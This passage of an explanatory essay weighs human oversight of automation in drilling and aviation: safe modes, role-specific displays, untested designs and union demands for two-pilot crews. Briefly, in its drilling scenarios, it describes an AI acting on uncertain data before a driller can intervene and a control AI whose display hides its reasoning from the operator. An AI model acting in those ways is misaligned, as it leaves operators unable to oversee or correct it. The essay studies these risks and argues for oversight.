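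Mihai and her co-authors describe three "what if" scenarios:

- An autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the driller cannot see enough to intervene in time.
- AI controls the well pressure while an operator supervises, but the display hides the basis for its decisions, so the operator loses track of the situation.
- A language model writes a faulty drilling plan, and its users do not understand the model's limitations.

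A safe mode would help most in the driller scenario, by giving the driller time. In the second scenario, it helps only if the system detects that something is wrong, because a model that is wrong but highly confident won't trigger the switch. It doesn't help with the faulty plan, because people may have approved the plan weeks before drilling began and there is no moment of handover.

Mihai also stresses that people in different roles need different information. A driller needs to know how uncertain the readings are and what the system is about to do, while a supervisor needs to know the system's limitations. Showing everything to everyone would make it harder to notice what matters. Systems from different suppliers may also assess the same well differently. Mihai wants software to detect and flag these disagreements, which seems a good use of it because the task is tedious for people and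 easy to specify.

Safe modes remain much less well tested with people than some simpler designs:

| Design | Tests with people |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits outside the controller | Years of service, mostly restraining human drivers and operators |
| Early warning before a takeover | Many simulator experiments, mainly with car drivers |
| AI assistant in a control room | Students in simulated plants, and Equinor's operators in a simulator |
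| Person answers before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments on other kinds of decision |
| Safe mode in automated drilling | The regulator's account describes scenarios but no trial with drillers |

Drilling companies already have simulators and drillers, so they could run a trial comparing an abrupt handover with a staged one after the same sensor fault. The trial could measure how often the well pressure leaves its safe range.

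### Fixing the number of people

Unions doubt that tests and design principles will withstand pressure to cut costs, and would rather have the law set staffing levels. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign page dated 30 November 2026, demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. The ITF, an international federation of transport unions, runs the campaign with the pilots' unions ALPA and IFALPA.

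Supporters of two-pilot crews argue that one pilot flies while the other monitors, and that the two check each other's decisions, share the work in an emergency and cover for illness. The ITF adds that junior pilots learn by sitting beside experienced ones, so removing the second seat would also damage the training of future captains. This effect is easy to overlook because it would appear years after the savings.

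The ITF also says decades of research show that the risks of flying with a single pilot outweigh any economic benefit. This claim goes further than the evidence, since the EU's study of reduced crews found only that nobody could demonstrate equal safety with current cockpits. The unions also have jobs to protect, as the campaign acknowledges when it warns that cabin crew and controllers could be next.

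Manufacturers argue that regulators should set the level of safety and let designers find ways to reach it, because a fixed crew size doesn't allow for what new equipment can do. They have a precedent in airliners, which once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Unions fought to keep the third seat, but in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation of airliners safely, and accident rates went on falling. The unions can reply that the two remaining pilots could still cover for each other, while a single pilot would have no such backup.

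Better rest is another argument for flexibility, but the benefit depends on the flight. On a 12-hour flight with three pilots and two always at the controls, each pilot can rest for four hours. If there are only two pilots and each rests for two and a half hours while the other flies alone, both get less rest, and the flight has only one pilot at the controls for five hours. On a shorter flight that already has only two pilots, the same arrangement would give them more rest than today's 45-minute naps.

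Flexibility is also hard to test. Suppose the present standard is one fatal accident per ten million flights. Showing with 95% confidence that a new crew arrangement is no worse would take about 30 million flights without a fatal accident, more than a year of the world's jet traffic at 2007–2016 rates. Regulators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as simulator trials and the reliability of individual devices.

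A minimum crew protects against only some failures of oversight. A second pilot shares the work, which gives the crew more time, and may notice a mistake the first pilot misses. But having more than one pilot did not make up for the information crews lacked about the 737 MAX or the practice the crew lacked on Air France 447. Crew rules would therefore have to come with requirements for training and for information about the aircraft's systems.

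Regulators can combine the two approaches. The American Part 53 rules for reactors let designers show that a plant needs no operator action, but still require someone to be responsible for it. In aviation, the unions' fixed requirement of two pilots seems the better rule for now, because inspectors can easily check it and manufacturers have not disclosed enough about the planned cockpits for outsiders to test them.
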